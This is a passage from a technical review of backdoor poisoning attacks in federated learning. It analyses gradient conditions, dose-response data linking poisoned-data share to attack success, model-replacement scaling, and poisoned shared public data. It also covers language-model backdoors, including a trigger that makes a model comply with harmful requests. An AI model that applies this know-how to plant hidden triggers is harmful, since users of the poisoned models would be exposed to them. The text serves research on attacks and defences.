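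$$-\eta\left[s\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|^2 + (1-s)\,\|g_{\text{main}}\|\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|\cos\theta\right]$$

so the backdoor loss falls whenever

$$\frac{\|g_{\text{bd}}\|}{\|g_{\text{main}}\|} > -\frac{1-s}{s}\cos\theta$$

If the gradients directly oppose each other, $\cos\theta = -1$ and the factor is 49. In a mild conflict, with $\cos\theta = -0.1$, it is 4.9. If the gradients are perpendicular, a backdoor gradient of any size is enough, and $s$ affects only the speed of learning. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified perpendicular gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied this property in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* after finding that existing defences often fail against certain attacks.

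Gradient sizes also change during training. Under cross-entropy, the error signal for an example's label is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. If the model gives a clean plane the label "plane" with a probability of 0.99, the signal is 0.01. If it gives a triggered plane the target label "horse" with a probability of 0.01, the signal is 0.99. That is 99 times as large, about twice the ratio needed at $s = 2\%$. Clean examples that the model still gets wrong also have large gradients, but at the minimum of the clean loss all the clean gradients cancel out.

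A backdoor that moves the model away from this minimum brings the main gradient back. In one dimension, let the main loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$ at a distance $\delta$ from its minimum, and let the backdoor gradient have a constant size $b$. The two balance when

$$\delta = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b}{h}, \qquad \text{added main loss} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^2\frac{b^2}{h}$$

Raising $s$ from $1\%$ to $2\%$ about doubles the displacement and quadruples the damage to the main task, but the damage at $1\%$ is very small. The real damage is probably smaller than this estimate, because $b$ shrinks as the model learns the backdoor.

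### Several local steps

Clients normally take many steps before they report to the server. The simple rule already fails at the second step, because each client computes its second gradient at its own new position. If $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of client $k$'s loss, its model after two steps is approximately

$$w_t - 2\eta\, g_k + \eta^2 H_k\, g_k$$

Averaging these models produces the term $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} H_k g_k$. Central training on the pooled data would produce the average $H_k$ multiplied by the average $g_k$. The two agree when all clients have similar data and poison the same share of it. They generally differ when a few clients hold all the poison, so the same $s$ can lead to different shared models depending on how the poison is distributed among clients.

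Clients may also take different numbers of steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, showed that FedAvg then optimises a different objective from the intended one. A client's weight in this objective is proportional to its share of the data times its number of local steps, $\tau_k$. For a simple quadratic loss they proved that the model converges to the minimum of the reweighted objective, provided that the learning rate is small and every client takes part. Applied to poisoning, their weights give an effective dose of

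$$s_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,\tau_k\,r_k}{\sum_k n_k\,\tau_k}$$

If all clients make the same number of passes over their data, $\tau_k$ is proportional to $n_k$, so dataset size counts twice. *FedShuffle* (2022) works through such a case, in which the weights are proportional to $n_k^2$. Suppose one poisoned client has 2,000 examples and a local rate of 20%, and nine clean clients have 1,000 examples each. The poisoned client holds 18.2% of the data, so $s$ is 3.6%, but its weight in the reweighted objective is 4/13, or 30.8%, which makes the effective dose 6.2%.

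By this formula, a client that trains for longer always has more influence. However, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) cites a finding that more local epochs at malicious clients raise attack success only up to a point, after which the local model has moved too far from the shared one. The optimiser also matters. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient steps, rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so doubling the share of poison need not double its contribution to the update.

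The pooled share is therefore an approximation in realistic training, and experiments have to show how good an approximation it is.

### Dose and response in *Federated Art Chase*

Perifanis and Pavlidis started from an image network that already recognised 97.5% of test sketches. They froze all of it except the last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the total. Ten clients then trained this layer for 50 rounds. In every round, each client made one pass through its data with Adam in batches of 128, or roughly 7 to 14 steps, so the one-step derivation does not strictly apply.

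The clients held different mixtures of classes and different amounts of data. Each malicious client poisoned 20% of its sketches, so the poisoned share of all clients' data should be 20% of the malicious clients' share, and the published counts match this.

| Malicious clients | Their share of the data | Poisoned sketches out of 12,310 | $s$ | ASR | MTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.42% | 97.64% |
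| 1 | 9.8% | 242 | 2.0% | 0.73% | 97.64% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 843 | 6.8% | 21.87% | 97.34% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 1,234 | 10.0% | 31.27% | 97.10% |
| 10 | 100% | 2,462 | 20.0% | 54.71% | 96.84% |

The ASR at first rises much faster than the dose, then slightly slower. Going from one malicious client to three multiplies the number of poisoned sketches by 3.5 and the ASR above the background rate by about 70. Going from three to ten multiplies the number of poisoned sketches by 2.9 and the ASR above the background rate by 2.5. A threshold in the metric may explain part of the early jump. A triggered sketch counts as a success only when "donut" outscores every other class, so a small dose can raise the donut score on thousands of sketches without changing many predictions.

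MTA fell by at most 0.80 percentage points, or 40 of the 5,000 test sketches. In the run with ten malicious clients, it dropped to 95.88% at round 10 and then partly recovered. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the recovery to the last layer learning to separate triggered sketches from clean ones. That fits the argument about angles, since the two tasks conflict only until the model can distinguish their inputs. About 80% of the test sketches were also in the data used for the earlier central training, so MTA here mostly measures how well the model retained what it had already learned.

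In the run with ten malicious clients, every client poisoned 20% of its data, so averaging with clean clients did not dilute the backdoor. The ASR was still only 54.71%, so something other than dilution also limited it. One likely reason is that the network was frozen except for its last layer, which can use the trigger only as far as the existing features respond to it. Full training could create a feature for the trigger. In the language models of Zhao and colleagues, a poisoned share of 2%, which had almost no effect here, was enough for an ASR above 70%.

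The length of training also limited the ASR. The curves were still climbing when training stopped after 50 rounds, so the figures do not show the backdoor's final strength. With five malicious clients, the ASR rose from 27.31% to 31.27% in the last ten rounds, and with ten it did not reach 50% until round 38. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers drew a new set of malicious clients for each setting instead of adding to the previous set. Some of the differences between rows may therefore reflect which clients they happened to draw.

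The pooled share and the number of malicious clients rise almost in step when $r$ is fixed, so these backdoor runs cannot show which is the better predictor. The label-flipping runs, in which malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts, separate the two. With five malicious clients, 0.60% of test circles were misread as donuts, the same as in the control run. With three, the figure rose to 12.60%. The five held half of the training data but only 296 of the 1,381 circles (21.4%), while the three held 34.3% of the data but 64.3% of the circles.

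As with the relabelled planes in the toy example, the majority label should prevail, which explains why the five clients failed. By the same reasoning, three clients with 64.3% of the circles should have done far better than 12.6%. Several features of the experiment probably held them back. The model had learned to recognise circles before the attack began, and 403 of the 500 test circles came from that earlier training set. The clients' circles were unusual drawings, because the researchers had picked the ones that were hardest for the model to recognise. The rate was also still rising slowly, from 11.80% at round 40.

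When all ten clients relabelled their circles, the model misread more than half of the test circles by round 6. MTA ended 9.70 points below the control run, equivalent to 485 of the 5,000 test sketches. Misread circles account for essentially all of this loss. The model misread 489 of the 500 test circles, but the control model had also misread three circles as donuts, so the expected loss was 486 sketches.

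### The Backdoor Signal-to-Noise Ratio

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure the dose inside the averaged update itself. Ten clients fine-tuned language models with about 7 billion parameters for 100 rounds, training only a small set of added parameters. The researchers describe the update from an affected client, meaning one with poisoned data, as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \text{noise}$$

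where $\lambda$ is the effective contribution of the poison. Nobody knows the true direction of the backdoor, so they estimate it by subtracting the mean update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients and scaling the result to length 1:

$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\|\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

The Backdoor Signal-to-Noise Ratio (BSNR) splits the averaged update $\Delta$ into a part along $\hat v$ and a part at right angles to it, and compares their squared lengths:

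$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\|(\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\|^2}{\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\|^2}$$

If the part along $\hat v$ has length 1 and the rest has length 2, the BSNR is 1/4. The "noise" in the denominator is mostly useful learning of the main task.

The BSNR rises early in training, because the model has a high loss on triggered inputs and the updates from affected clients all point in roughly the same direction. It peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest, then decays as the model comes to give the attacker's output, because the poisoned examples then produce little gradient and updates from affected and clean clients become alike. The BSNR tracks how fast the model is learning the backdoor and the ASR tracks how much it has learned, so a low BSNR late in training can mean that the backdoor is fully in place.

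Zhao and colleagues also found that the peak BSNR rose with the share of affected clients, $\rho$, until about half were affected, and then fell. They argue that the fall is a measurement effect and that the backdoor does not weaken, because with few clean clients left, the clean average becomes an unstable reference and the estimated direction gets worse.

The attack results support the second part of this claim, since the ASR continued to rise when more than half the clients were affected. The rest of the explanation is less complete. If updates within each group scatter independently around their mean, the error in the difference between the two means has a variance proportional to $1/[\rho(1-\rho)]$. This variance is smallest when half the clients are affected, and it is the same when one in ten is affected as when nine in ten are. The squared signal in the averaged update grows as $\rho^2$.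 If scatter dominates the estimate, the BSNR should therefore be roughly proportional to $\rho^3(1-\rho)$, which peaks when three quarters of the clients are affected. Noise in the reference can thus make the BSNR fall, but in this simple model the fall starts at a higher proportion of affected clients than the researchers observed.

A real effect may contribute. As $\rho$ increased, the peak came earlier in training, when main-task updates were probably still large. Large updates increase the denominator, which lowers the ratio even if the backdoor signal is strong. The estimate of the direction also has a systematic error. By the paper's decomposition, the difference between the two means is $\lambda(\Delta^{\text{bd}} - \Delta^{\text{task}})$, so $\hat v$ contains some of the main task with its sign reversed. This is harmless only while the backdoor part is much larger than the main-task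 part.

The paper also states that the BSNR grows in proportion to $\rho$ when $\rho$ is below one half, but the formula squares the signal, so doubling $\rho$ should roughly quadruple the ratio if everything else stays the same. The BSNR is best used to identify when a backdoor is being learned, and its height is a poor basis for comparing doses. Computing it also requires knowing which clients are clean, and in the main experiments every client held some poison, so there was no clean group to use.

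### Model replacement

Averaging weakens a backdoor because the server multiplies each client's update by a weight $p$, such as 1/10. A client that controls what it sends can multiply its update by a factor $\gamma$ beforehand, so that the shared model becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + p\,\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{mal}} + \sum_{\text{others}} p_k\,\Delta_k$$

When $p\gamma = 1$, the enlargement offsets the dilution. Late in training, when the honest updates largely cancel one another, this makes the new shared model close to the attacker's own model. The model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues relies on this effect. For a client that takes a single gradient step, enlarging the update has the same effect as raising the learning rate at that client alone.

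"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" (2018) reported that in a word-prediction experiment with about 80,000 participants, compromising 8 was enough for a backdoor accuracy of 50%, while data poisoning needed 400, or 50 times as many. The paper's detailed results give 0.01% and 2.5% of participants, but 2.5% of 80,000 is 2,000, which would make the difference 250-fold.

Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers it less realistic than data poisoning, on the grounds that replacing the model undetected typically takes privileged access and precise control over aggregation. *CARVY-FL* (2026) still uses a backdoor with model replacement as its main threat. In the 2018 experiments, the attackers controlled only their own clients, not the server, yet backdoor accuracy was high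 even when they enlarged their updates by less than full replacement requires. But very large updates are easy to limit. In *BackFed*'s tests on CIFAR-10, malicious clients that sent enlarged updates in a single round reached an ASR of 99.4% under plain FedAvg, but 0.0% when the server capped the length of updates.

Enlarging an update can also damage the main task, because $\gamma$ multiplies the whole update, not only the backdoor. A client's model picks up peculiarities of its own small dataset, which averaging normally evens out across clients. Full replacement removes that protection and gives everyone a model that one client trained. In the one-dimensional example above, the added main loss grows with the square of the displacement, so raising $p\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the displacement ten times as large and that loss a hundred times as large. If $p\gamma$ exceeds 1, the shared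 model overshoots the model that the attacker trained to do both tasks.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran into the problem with their pixel-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10. The attacker needed 20,000 clean images, two-fifths of the training set, because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. An ordinary client had 640 images. With their other backdoors, a single enlarged update left main-task accuracy unaffected, and planting ten word-prediction backdoors at once lowered it by less than one point. The word predictor still worked even when the attacker enlarged the update well beyond full replacement, probably because the attacker had trained it to change one word after one particular sentence, which left little else in the update to enlarge.

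## What happens to both scores as the poisoned share rises

When clients send their updates without enlarging them, the ASR usually follows an S-shaped curve as the poisoned share rises. It stays near the background rate at very small shares, climbs steeply over a fairly narrow range and then levels off close to 100%. The MTA barely changes. Few experiments cover the whole curve, so one has to piece it together from studies with different models, triggers and training times.

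The curve is steep in the middle partly because the ASR counts each input as either a full success or a failure. Seddik and Seddik's formula for a linear classifier produces the same bend. In the earlier example, the ASR is 2% without poison, 7% with 0.25% of one class poisoned, 31% with 1%, 84% with 4% and 96% with 10%. The last figure is rough because the formula assumes a small poisoned share.

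### Evenly spread poison in language models

Zhao and colleagues came closest to a controlled sweep of the pooled share in federated learning. Their main experiments spread the poison evenly across ten clients, so $r$ and $s$ were equal. The clients held IID data and fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on the question-answering sets TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions. Training ran for 100 rounds, and each client made one pass through its local data per round. The clients used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers. The trigger was either the word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "tq", inserted into the question.

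Most of the rise in attack success rate (ASR) happened below a poisoned share of 2%, where the ASR was above 70%. It leveled off near 95% at a share of 6%.

At a 10% poisoning rate, the ASR ranged from 92.8% to 99.5% across the two models, two datasets and two kinds of trigger. The ordinary word worked about as well as the rare strings. Both kinds had already reached the plateau at 10%, so these results don't show whether a rare trigger needs a lower poisoning rate.

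Zhao and colleagues report that main-task accuracy fell only marginally as the poisoning rate rose. At a 10% poisoning rate, the models answered 44% to 47% of TriviaQA questions and about 30% of SimpleQuestions questions correctly. Switching between the two kinds of trigger changed these scores by up to 1.3 points, so a difference of about one point between poisoning rates is weak evidence that more poison harms the main task.

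### Much smaller shares on CIFAR-10

Syros and colleagues obtained strong backdoors with about a tenth as much poison. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and IID data. In each round, the server picked half the clients at random, and each made two passes through its data in batches of 64. A fifth of all clients were malicious and planted the plane-to-horse backdoor.

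Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 85.5% at a poisoning rate of 1.25% to 96.6% at 2.5% and 98.4% at 5%. Main-task accuracy (MTA) barely changed, at 87.55%, 87.32% and 87.40% respectively, against 87.56% with no poison. If the clients split the 50,000 training images evenly, each malicious client held about 12 poisoned plane images at the lowest rate, or roughly 120 across the whole federation.

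Main-task accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points, equivalent to 24 of the 10,000 test images, and the loss did not grow with the poisoning rate. But if all 24 images were planes, accuracy on planes would have fallen by 2.4 points.

Syros and colleagues' comparison of training settings includes a second run with the same learning rate, batch size, number of local epochs, poisoning rate and client share as the 1.25% run. Its ASR was 93.9% instead of 85.5%, and its MTA was 87.03% instead of 87.55%. The MTA difference between these nominally identical runs is larger than the difference between any two poisoning rates. The ASR difference makes the exact ASR at 1.25% uncertain, although both values are below the 96.6% measured at 2.5%.

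The setting also favoured the attacker. Syros and colleagues searched a grid of training settings and kept ten in which the lowest poisoning rate gave an ASR of at least 85% and an MTA of at least 80%. The CIFAR-10 sweep uses one of these ten, so it shows what a small amount of poisoning can do but may overstate the usual effect.

The other two datasets gave similar results. On CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes and 150 clients, the ASR was 94.6% at a poisoning rate of 1.25% and 98.65% at 2.5%. The MTA fell from 74.71% without poison to 74.61% and 74.49%. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the ASR with 100 clients was 98.50% and 97.75% at the same two rates. All the EMNIST success rates are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests 400 test images, so the fall amounts to three images. The ASR on EMNIST had evidently levelled off by the lowest rate.

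### Why 0.25% can work where 2% fails

The table lists these results alongside those of Perifanis and Pavlidis, who froze all but the last layer of their network. The poisoned shares for Syros and colleagues assume that every client has the same amount of data.

| Study | Approximate pooled share | ASR | Change in MTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syros and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 85.5% | −0.01 points |
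| Syros and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 96.6% | −0.24 points |
| Syros and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.95% | 98.4% | −0.16 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2% | above 70% | marginal |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6% and more | near 95% | marginal |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 2.0% | 0.73% | none |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 6.8% | 21.87% | −0.30 points |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 10.0% | 31.27% | −0.54 points |
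| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 20.0% | 54.71% | −0.80 points |

A backdoor needed only one poisoned example in 400 in one experiment but had almost no effect at one in 50 in another. Total exposure to poison was similar in the two, so longer training may not explain the difference, even though Syros and colleagues followed their runs for 200 rounds and the frozen network trained for only 50. Estimated exposure is the number of passes over poisoned examples, multiplied by the client's weight in the average and summed over all rounds. In the CIFAR-10 run at the lowest rate, about five malicious clients took part in a typical round. Each made two passes over 12 poisoned images and had a weight of 1/25, giving 4.8 per round and about 960 in total. The single malicious client in the frozen-network run had 242 poisoned sketches and a weight of 9.8%, giving about 24 per round and 1,200 in total.

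This comparison is rough because it ignores differences in batch size and optimiser. Still, a factor of 1.2 in the wrong direction can't explain why one ASR is 85.5% and the other is 0.73%.

A better explanation is which parts of the model the clients could train. ResNet-18 could learn to detect the corner pattern, while the frozen network could only use its existing features. LoRA also trains few parameters, but they are inside the model and can change the input to later layers.

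The number of classes the backdoor had to cover probably contributed too. All of the 120 or so poisoned photographs were planes, and the ASR measured success only on planes. The 242 poisoned sketches came from up to ten classes, or about 24 per class on average, and the trigger was supposed to work on nine classes.

Trigger strength also matters, as in the earlier formulas. The attack method can shift the curve even when the data and network stay the same. In Syros and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an attack called Chameleon, which also changes how malicious clients train, reached an ASR of 100% at all three poisoning rates. The two experiments differ in all of these ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of each difference.

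### Central training as a baseline

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested backdoors under central training, which removes the effect of averaging client updates. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner, and the training set had 8,000 images. At the lowest poisoning rate, 5% (400 images), the ASR was already at least 96.7% for every model and dataset. Raising the rate to 10% or 20% added at most 2.2 points, so the study covers only the plateau in ASR.

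The frozen network reached only 54.71% even without clean clients to dilute the poison. Two of the three central classifiers reached about 99%, although they were linear and so as simple as the frozen network's last layer. They worked directly on the pixels and could give weight to the white square itself, which helps to explain the difference.

Preprocessing may have flattened the curve for these two linear models. Both rescaled each pixel by its standard deviation over the training set. On MNIST the corner is nearly always black in clean images, so a corner pixel that is white in a share $r$ of the images has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$. The trigger then changes the rescaled pixel by

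$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}$$

which is 4.6 at a rate of 5% and 2.5 at 20%. The rarer the trigger, the stronger it becomes. The quantity that controls the ASR in Seddik and Seddik's linear formula, $rA^2$, is then $1/(1-r)$, which rises only from 1.05 to 1.25 between the two rates. One would therefore expect almost the same ASR at both, as the study found.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K without a defense. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.19% and 0.15% in the two smaller models but 97.02% in the largest. With 10% poisoned, it was above 97% in all three. Raising the poisoned share from 1% to 10% lowered clean accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.35 points. The threshold for a successful backdoor was therefore below 1% for the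 largest model and between 1% and 10% for the others.

The useful range was much higher in other experiments. *Research on Impact of Backdoor Poisoning Ratio on Deep Learning Model* (2025) used CIFAR-10 and found that the ASR gradually rose to about 81%, while average accuracy fell from 73% to 71%. It gives 20% to 30% as the "necessary poisoning ratio", enough for a high ASR without an excessive loss of accuracy. That is about a hundred times the pooled share with which Syros and colleagues reached an ASR of 85.5%, also on CIFAR-10. The necessary ratio evidently depends on the model, the trigger and the training, so it can't be determined from the dataset alone.

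### Where main-task accuracy falls

Clear drops in MTA appear mostly when tens of percent of the training data are poisoned. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, lost 0.50 points on Fashion-MNIST at 5% poison, 0.25 at 10% and 3.30 at 20%. The random forest had little trouble keeping the main task and the backdoor task apart, so it lost only 0.10 points at 20%.

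Zhu and colleagues measured moderate losses in clean accuracy at a default poisoning rate of 10%. They trained a narrow 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 under ten attacks, with no defence. Clean accuracy averaged 89.78%, compared with 91.19% without poison, and the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 93.21%. A simple patch trigger lowered clean accuracy by 0.73 points, about half the average loss of 1.41, so the loss depended on the kind of attack as well as the amount of poison.

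The same paper has results for poisoning rates up to 50%, but these are for models trained with its own defence. The defence adds a small side branch to the network, steers the backdoor into it during training and then removes the branch. Accuracy dropped when the poisoning rate exceeded 30% for an attack called WaNet and 40% for one called Dynamic. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drops to a shortage of clean data. WaNet puts triggers on another 20% of the images without changing their labels, and Dynamic does the same to another 10%, so at a poisoning rate of 50% only 30% of the images remain unaltered under WaNet and 40% under Dynamic.

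That explanation is plausible, but the defence itself also affects accuracy. With two simpler attacks, accuracy was relatively low even at a poisoning rate of only 1%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the side branch had captured some ordinary knowledge, which the model lost when they removed the branch. The results at high poisoning rates therefore can't show how much the poison alone would have lowered accuracy.

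*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports a total collapse in tests where several malicious clients each trained on one part of a larger trigger. Ten clients with non-IID data took part in each round, and the malicious ones enlarged their updates. As the number of poisoned examples in each training batch of 64 rose, the ASR first increased and then fell, because the attackers were enlarging models that had become bad at the main task.

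When all 64 examples were poisoned, the shared MNIST model labelled every digit as the target, so the ASR was 100% and the MTA about 10%. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the shared model had to relearn the main task. Its accuracy returned to normal after 90 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Tiny ImageNet.

The formula for the mixed loss explains the MNIST result. At $r = 1$ the weight on the main task is zero, so a model that always gives the target label fits the training data perfectly. Training needs clean examples to tie that label to the trigger. The ASR of 100% is misleading because unmarked digits would have produced the target label just as often. If the attacker's updates had not been enlarged, averaging with honest clients would also have diluted the useless models. The experiment shows a limit on the local rate in model replacement, but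 it provides little evidence about how ordinary updates respond to a larger pooled share.

### Poison in shared public data

Some federated systems give every client the same public dataset in addition to its private data. Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied the case where only the public data contain poison. Their clients used different network architectures, so the server could not average parameters. The clients first trained on the public data and then on their private data. In later rounds, they shared their predictions on the public data and trained towards the average prediction, a technique called knowledge distillation.

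Five clients held IID portions of CIFAR-10 and shared 10,000 public synthetic images from generative AI models under an attacker's influence. The trigger was a small white square. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, the share of images poisoned in each class except the target, from 5% to 25%. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was around 75%, and it rose as the poisoning rate increased. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, which they attribute to the untouched private data.

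The pooled share can be calculated in two ways here. A rate of 5% means 50 poisoned images in each of nine classes, or 450 in total. If the clients divided 50,000 private images among themselves, the poison made up 0.75% of the 60,000 distinct images. But each client trained on all 10,000 public images and only its own 10,000 private ones, so the poison made up 2.25% of the images it saw. The second figure better reflects the poison's influence, since every client trained on poisoned images.

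Distillation also renews the backdoor. Every client has learned to give triggered images the target label, so their average prediction for those images is also that label, and all the clients train on it again. Using only a fifth of the public data in each round reduced the ASR by no more than 12%.

Main-task accuracy sometimes fell even when the private data was intact. In the four CIFAR-10 comparisons with non-IID private data and a poisoning rate of 20%, accuracy was 2.3 to 5.5 points lower than in runs without an attack, with the largest drop from 50.46% to 44.92%. A conventional attack by one client changed accuracy by less than a point in the same four settings, but it did not plant a working backdoor. On text, the poisoned public data lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others.

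The mislabelled public images are a likely cause of the losses on CIFAR-10. At a rate of 20%, the attacker relabels 200 of the 1,000 images in each of nine classes, so 2,800 of the 10,000 public images have the target label. A client with few private examples of a class depends more on the public data to recognise it. The clients whose accuracy stayed stable in the sweep were IID and had their own correct examples of every class.

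### Share or absolute number

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, so the poisoned share may not be the right variable. To test this further, they resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar success rates, even though those with a lower poisoning rate had also trained on far more clean text.

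They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate (ASR), even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, for every poisoned harmful request, the data included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. Half of all harmful requests were therefore poisoned at every dataset size, and the added clean data had little to do with the behaviour the attacker wanted to change.

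A short calculation shows why the count can matter more than the share in central training. With a learning rate $\eta$ and batches of size $B$, each poisoned example moves the model by about $\eta/B$ times its gradient. One pass over $N_p$ poisoned examples therefore moves it by roughly

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,N_p\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|$$

in the direction of the backdoor. The number of clean examples doesn't appear, because more clean data means more training steps, not smaller ones. Clean examples weaken the backdoor only if their gradients oppose it.

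In federated learning, the server then averages the clients' models. Suppose there are $K$ clients with $n$ examples each, and every client makes $E$ passes per round. The movement in one round becomes

$$\frac{\eta E}{B}\cdot\frac{N_p}{K}\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|, \qquad\text{while}\qquad s = \frac{N_p}{K n}$$

If the server picks clients at random, the first expression holds on average. It depends on the number of clients but not on how much data each one holds. For example, if ten clients hold 1,000 examples each and 100 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned, $s$ is 1%. Doubling every client's clean data halves $s$ to about 0.5% but leaves the movement per round unchanged. Adding ten clean clients of the same size instead halves both $s$ and the movement.

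The result of Souly and colleagues should therefore roughly carry over when existing clients all gather more clean data. When more clean clients join, the same number of poisoned examples may no longer be enough, although more training rounds could make up for the dilution. If only the clean clients gather more data, FedAvg gives them more weight, which dilutes the poison.

Two of their other observations complicate the use of a simple count of poisoned examples. When they continued training on clean data alone, the ASR slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In a federation, every round in which the server picks no poisoned client is a round of clean training. They also found that the model needed more poisoned examples when these made up a large part of each batch. They tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive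 training steps on poisoned data. A client with a high local rate puts many poisoned examples into each step, so its examples may raise the ASR less than the same number at a lower rate.

The number of poisoned images a backdoor needs also varies with the model and task. Zhu and colleagues' backdoor failed in two of the three models at a 1% poisoning rate, which would be about 12,800 images if they used the full ImageNet-1K training set of about 1.28 million. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Syros and colleagues, about 120 poisoned images were enough.

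## How many clients carry the poison and how often they take part

If the local rate $r$ stays fixed and all clients hold equal amounts of data, poisoning more clients raises the pooled share proportionally, since $s = mr$. The ASR should then follow the same S-shaped curve as before, and it roughly does in small federations. Zhao and colleagues kept $r$ at 10% in their experiments with ten clients. On both question-answering datasets, the ASR was below 1% with one affected client and above 60% with four, while MTA stayed fairly stable.

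*FedGraph* (2026) proposes a defence for federated fine-tuning of language models and includes a similar test of undefended FedAvg. The ASR was 13.27% with one compromised client, 15.31% with two and 72.63% with three. The federation probably had ten clients, because the detector wrongly flagged one in nine clean clients when one was compromised and one in eight when two were. The ASR also rose most sharply between one and three malicious clients out of ten in the sketch experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis.

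Thirty percent is not a general threshold, because Syros and colleagues obtained strong backdoors with 20% of clients malicious and only a few percent of those clients' data poisoned. They also tested 40% malicious clients with no defence, where each malicious client had 2.5 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones.

| Dataset | MTA, no attack | ASR, $m$ = 20% | MTA, $m$ = 20% | ASR, $m$ = 40% | MTA, $m$ = 40% |
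| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.48% | 92.1% | 86.56% | 99.6% | 86.05% |
| CINIC-10 | 74.71% | 98.65% | 74.49% | 99.6% | 74.47% |
| EMNIST | 87.74% | 94.75% | 87.78% | 100% | 87.65% |

Doubling the number of malicious clients raised the pooled share from about 0.5% to 1%. The ASR rose on all three datasets, but it started so high that it could rise by at most eight points. The 7.5-point rise on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. A run with the same training settings and the same 20% of clients, but half the local poisoning rate, reached 96.5%, 4.4 points above the 92.1% in the table. More poison is unlikely to have weakened the backdoor, so differences of a few points probably reflect chance.

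On CIFAR-10, MTA fell by 0.51 points when $m$ doubled, but the two nominally identical runs described earlier differed by 0.52 points. These results therefore give no clear sign that doubling $m$ harmed the main task.

### The same poison in few clients or many

Raising $m$ at a fixed $r$ both adds poison and spreads it over more clients. Testing whether the spread matters by itself requires holding $s$ constant.

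A simple model shows when it would matter. Let $g(r)$ be the distance that one poisoned client's update moves towards the backdoor in a round. With equal clients, all taking part, FedAvg moves the shared model by

$$m\,g(r)$$

If $g$ is proportional to $r$, the movement is proportional to $s$ and the arrangement makes no difference. If $g$ levels off as $r$ grows, spreading the poison makes the backdoor stronger. Suppose $g(r) = r/(r + 0.05)$, which reaches half its maximum at a local rate of 5%. The three arrangements of a 1% pooled share from the earlier example then give

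- 5 clients in 100 at 20%: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04
- 20 clients at 5%: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10
- 100 clients at 1%: 1.00 × 0.17 = 0.17

The effect of adding more poison to one client could plausibly level off when clients take many local steps. A heavily poisoned client may learn the backdoor early in the round, after which its poisoned examples produce little gradient. But spreading the poison too thinly across clients could weaken the attack if local training needs some minimum amount of poison to learn the trigger.

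In Zhao and colleagues' results, poison seems to work better when it is spread over more clients. With poison spread evenly over all ten clients, a pooled share of 2% gave an ASR above 70%. With four clients at a local rate of 10%, the ASR was above 60%, even though the pooled share was twice as large, at 4%.

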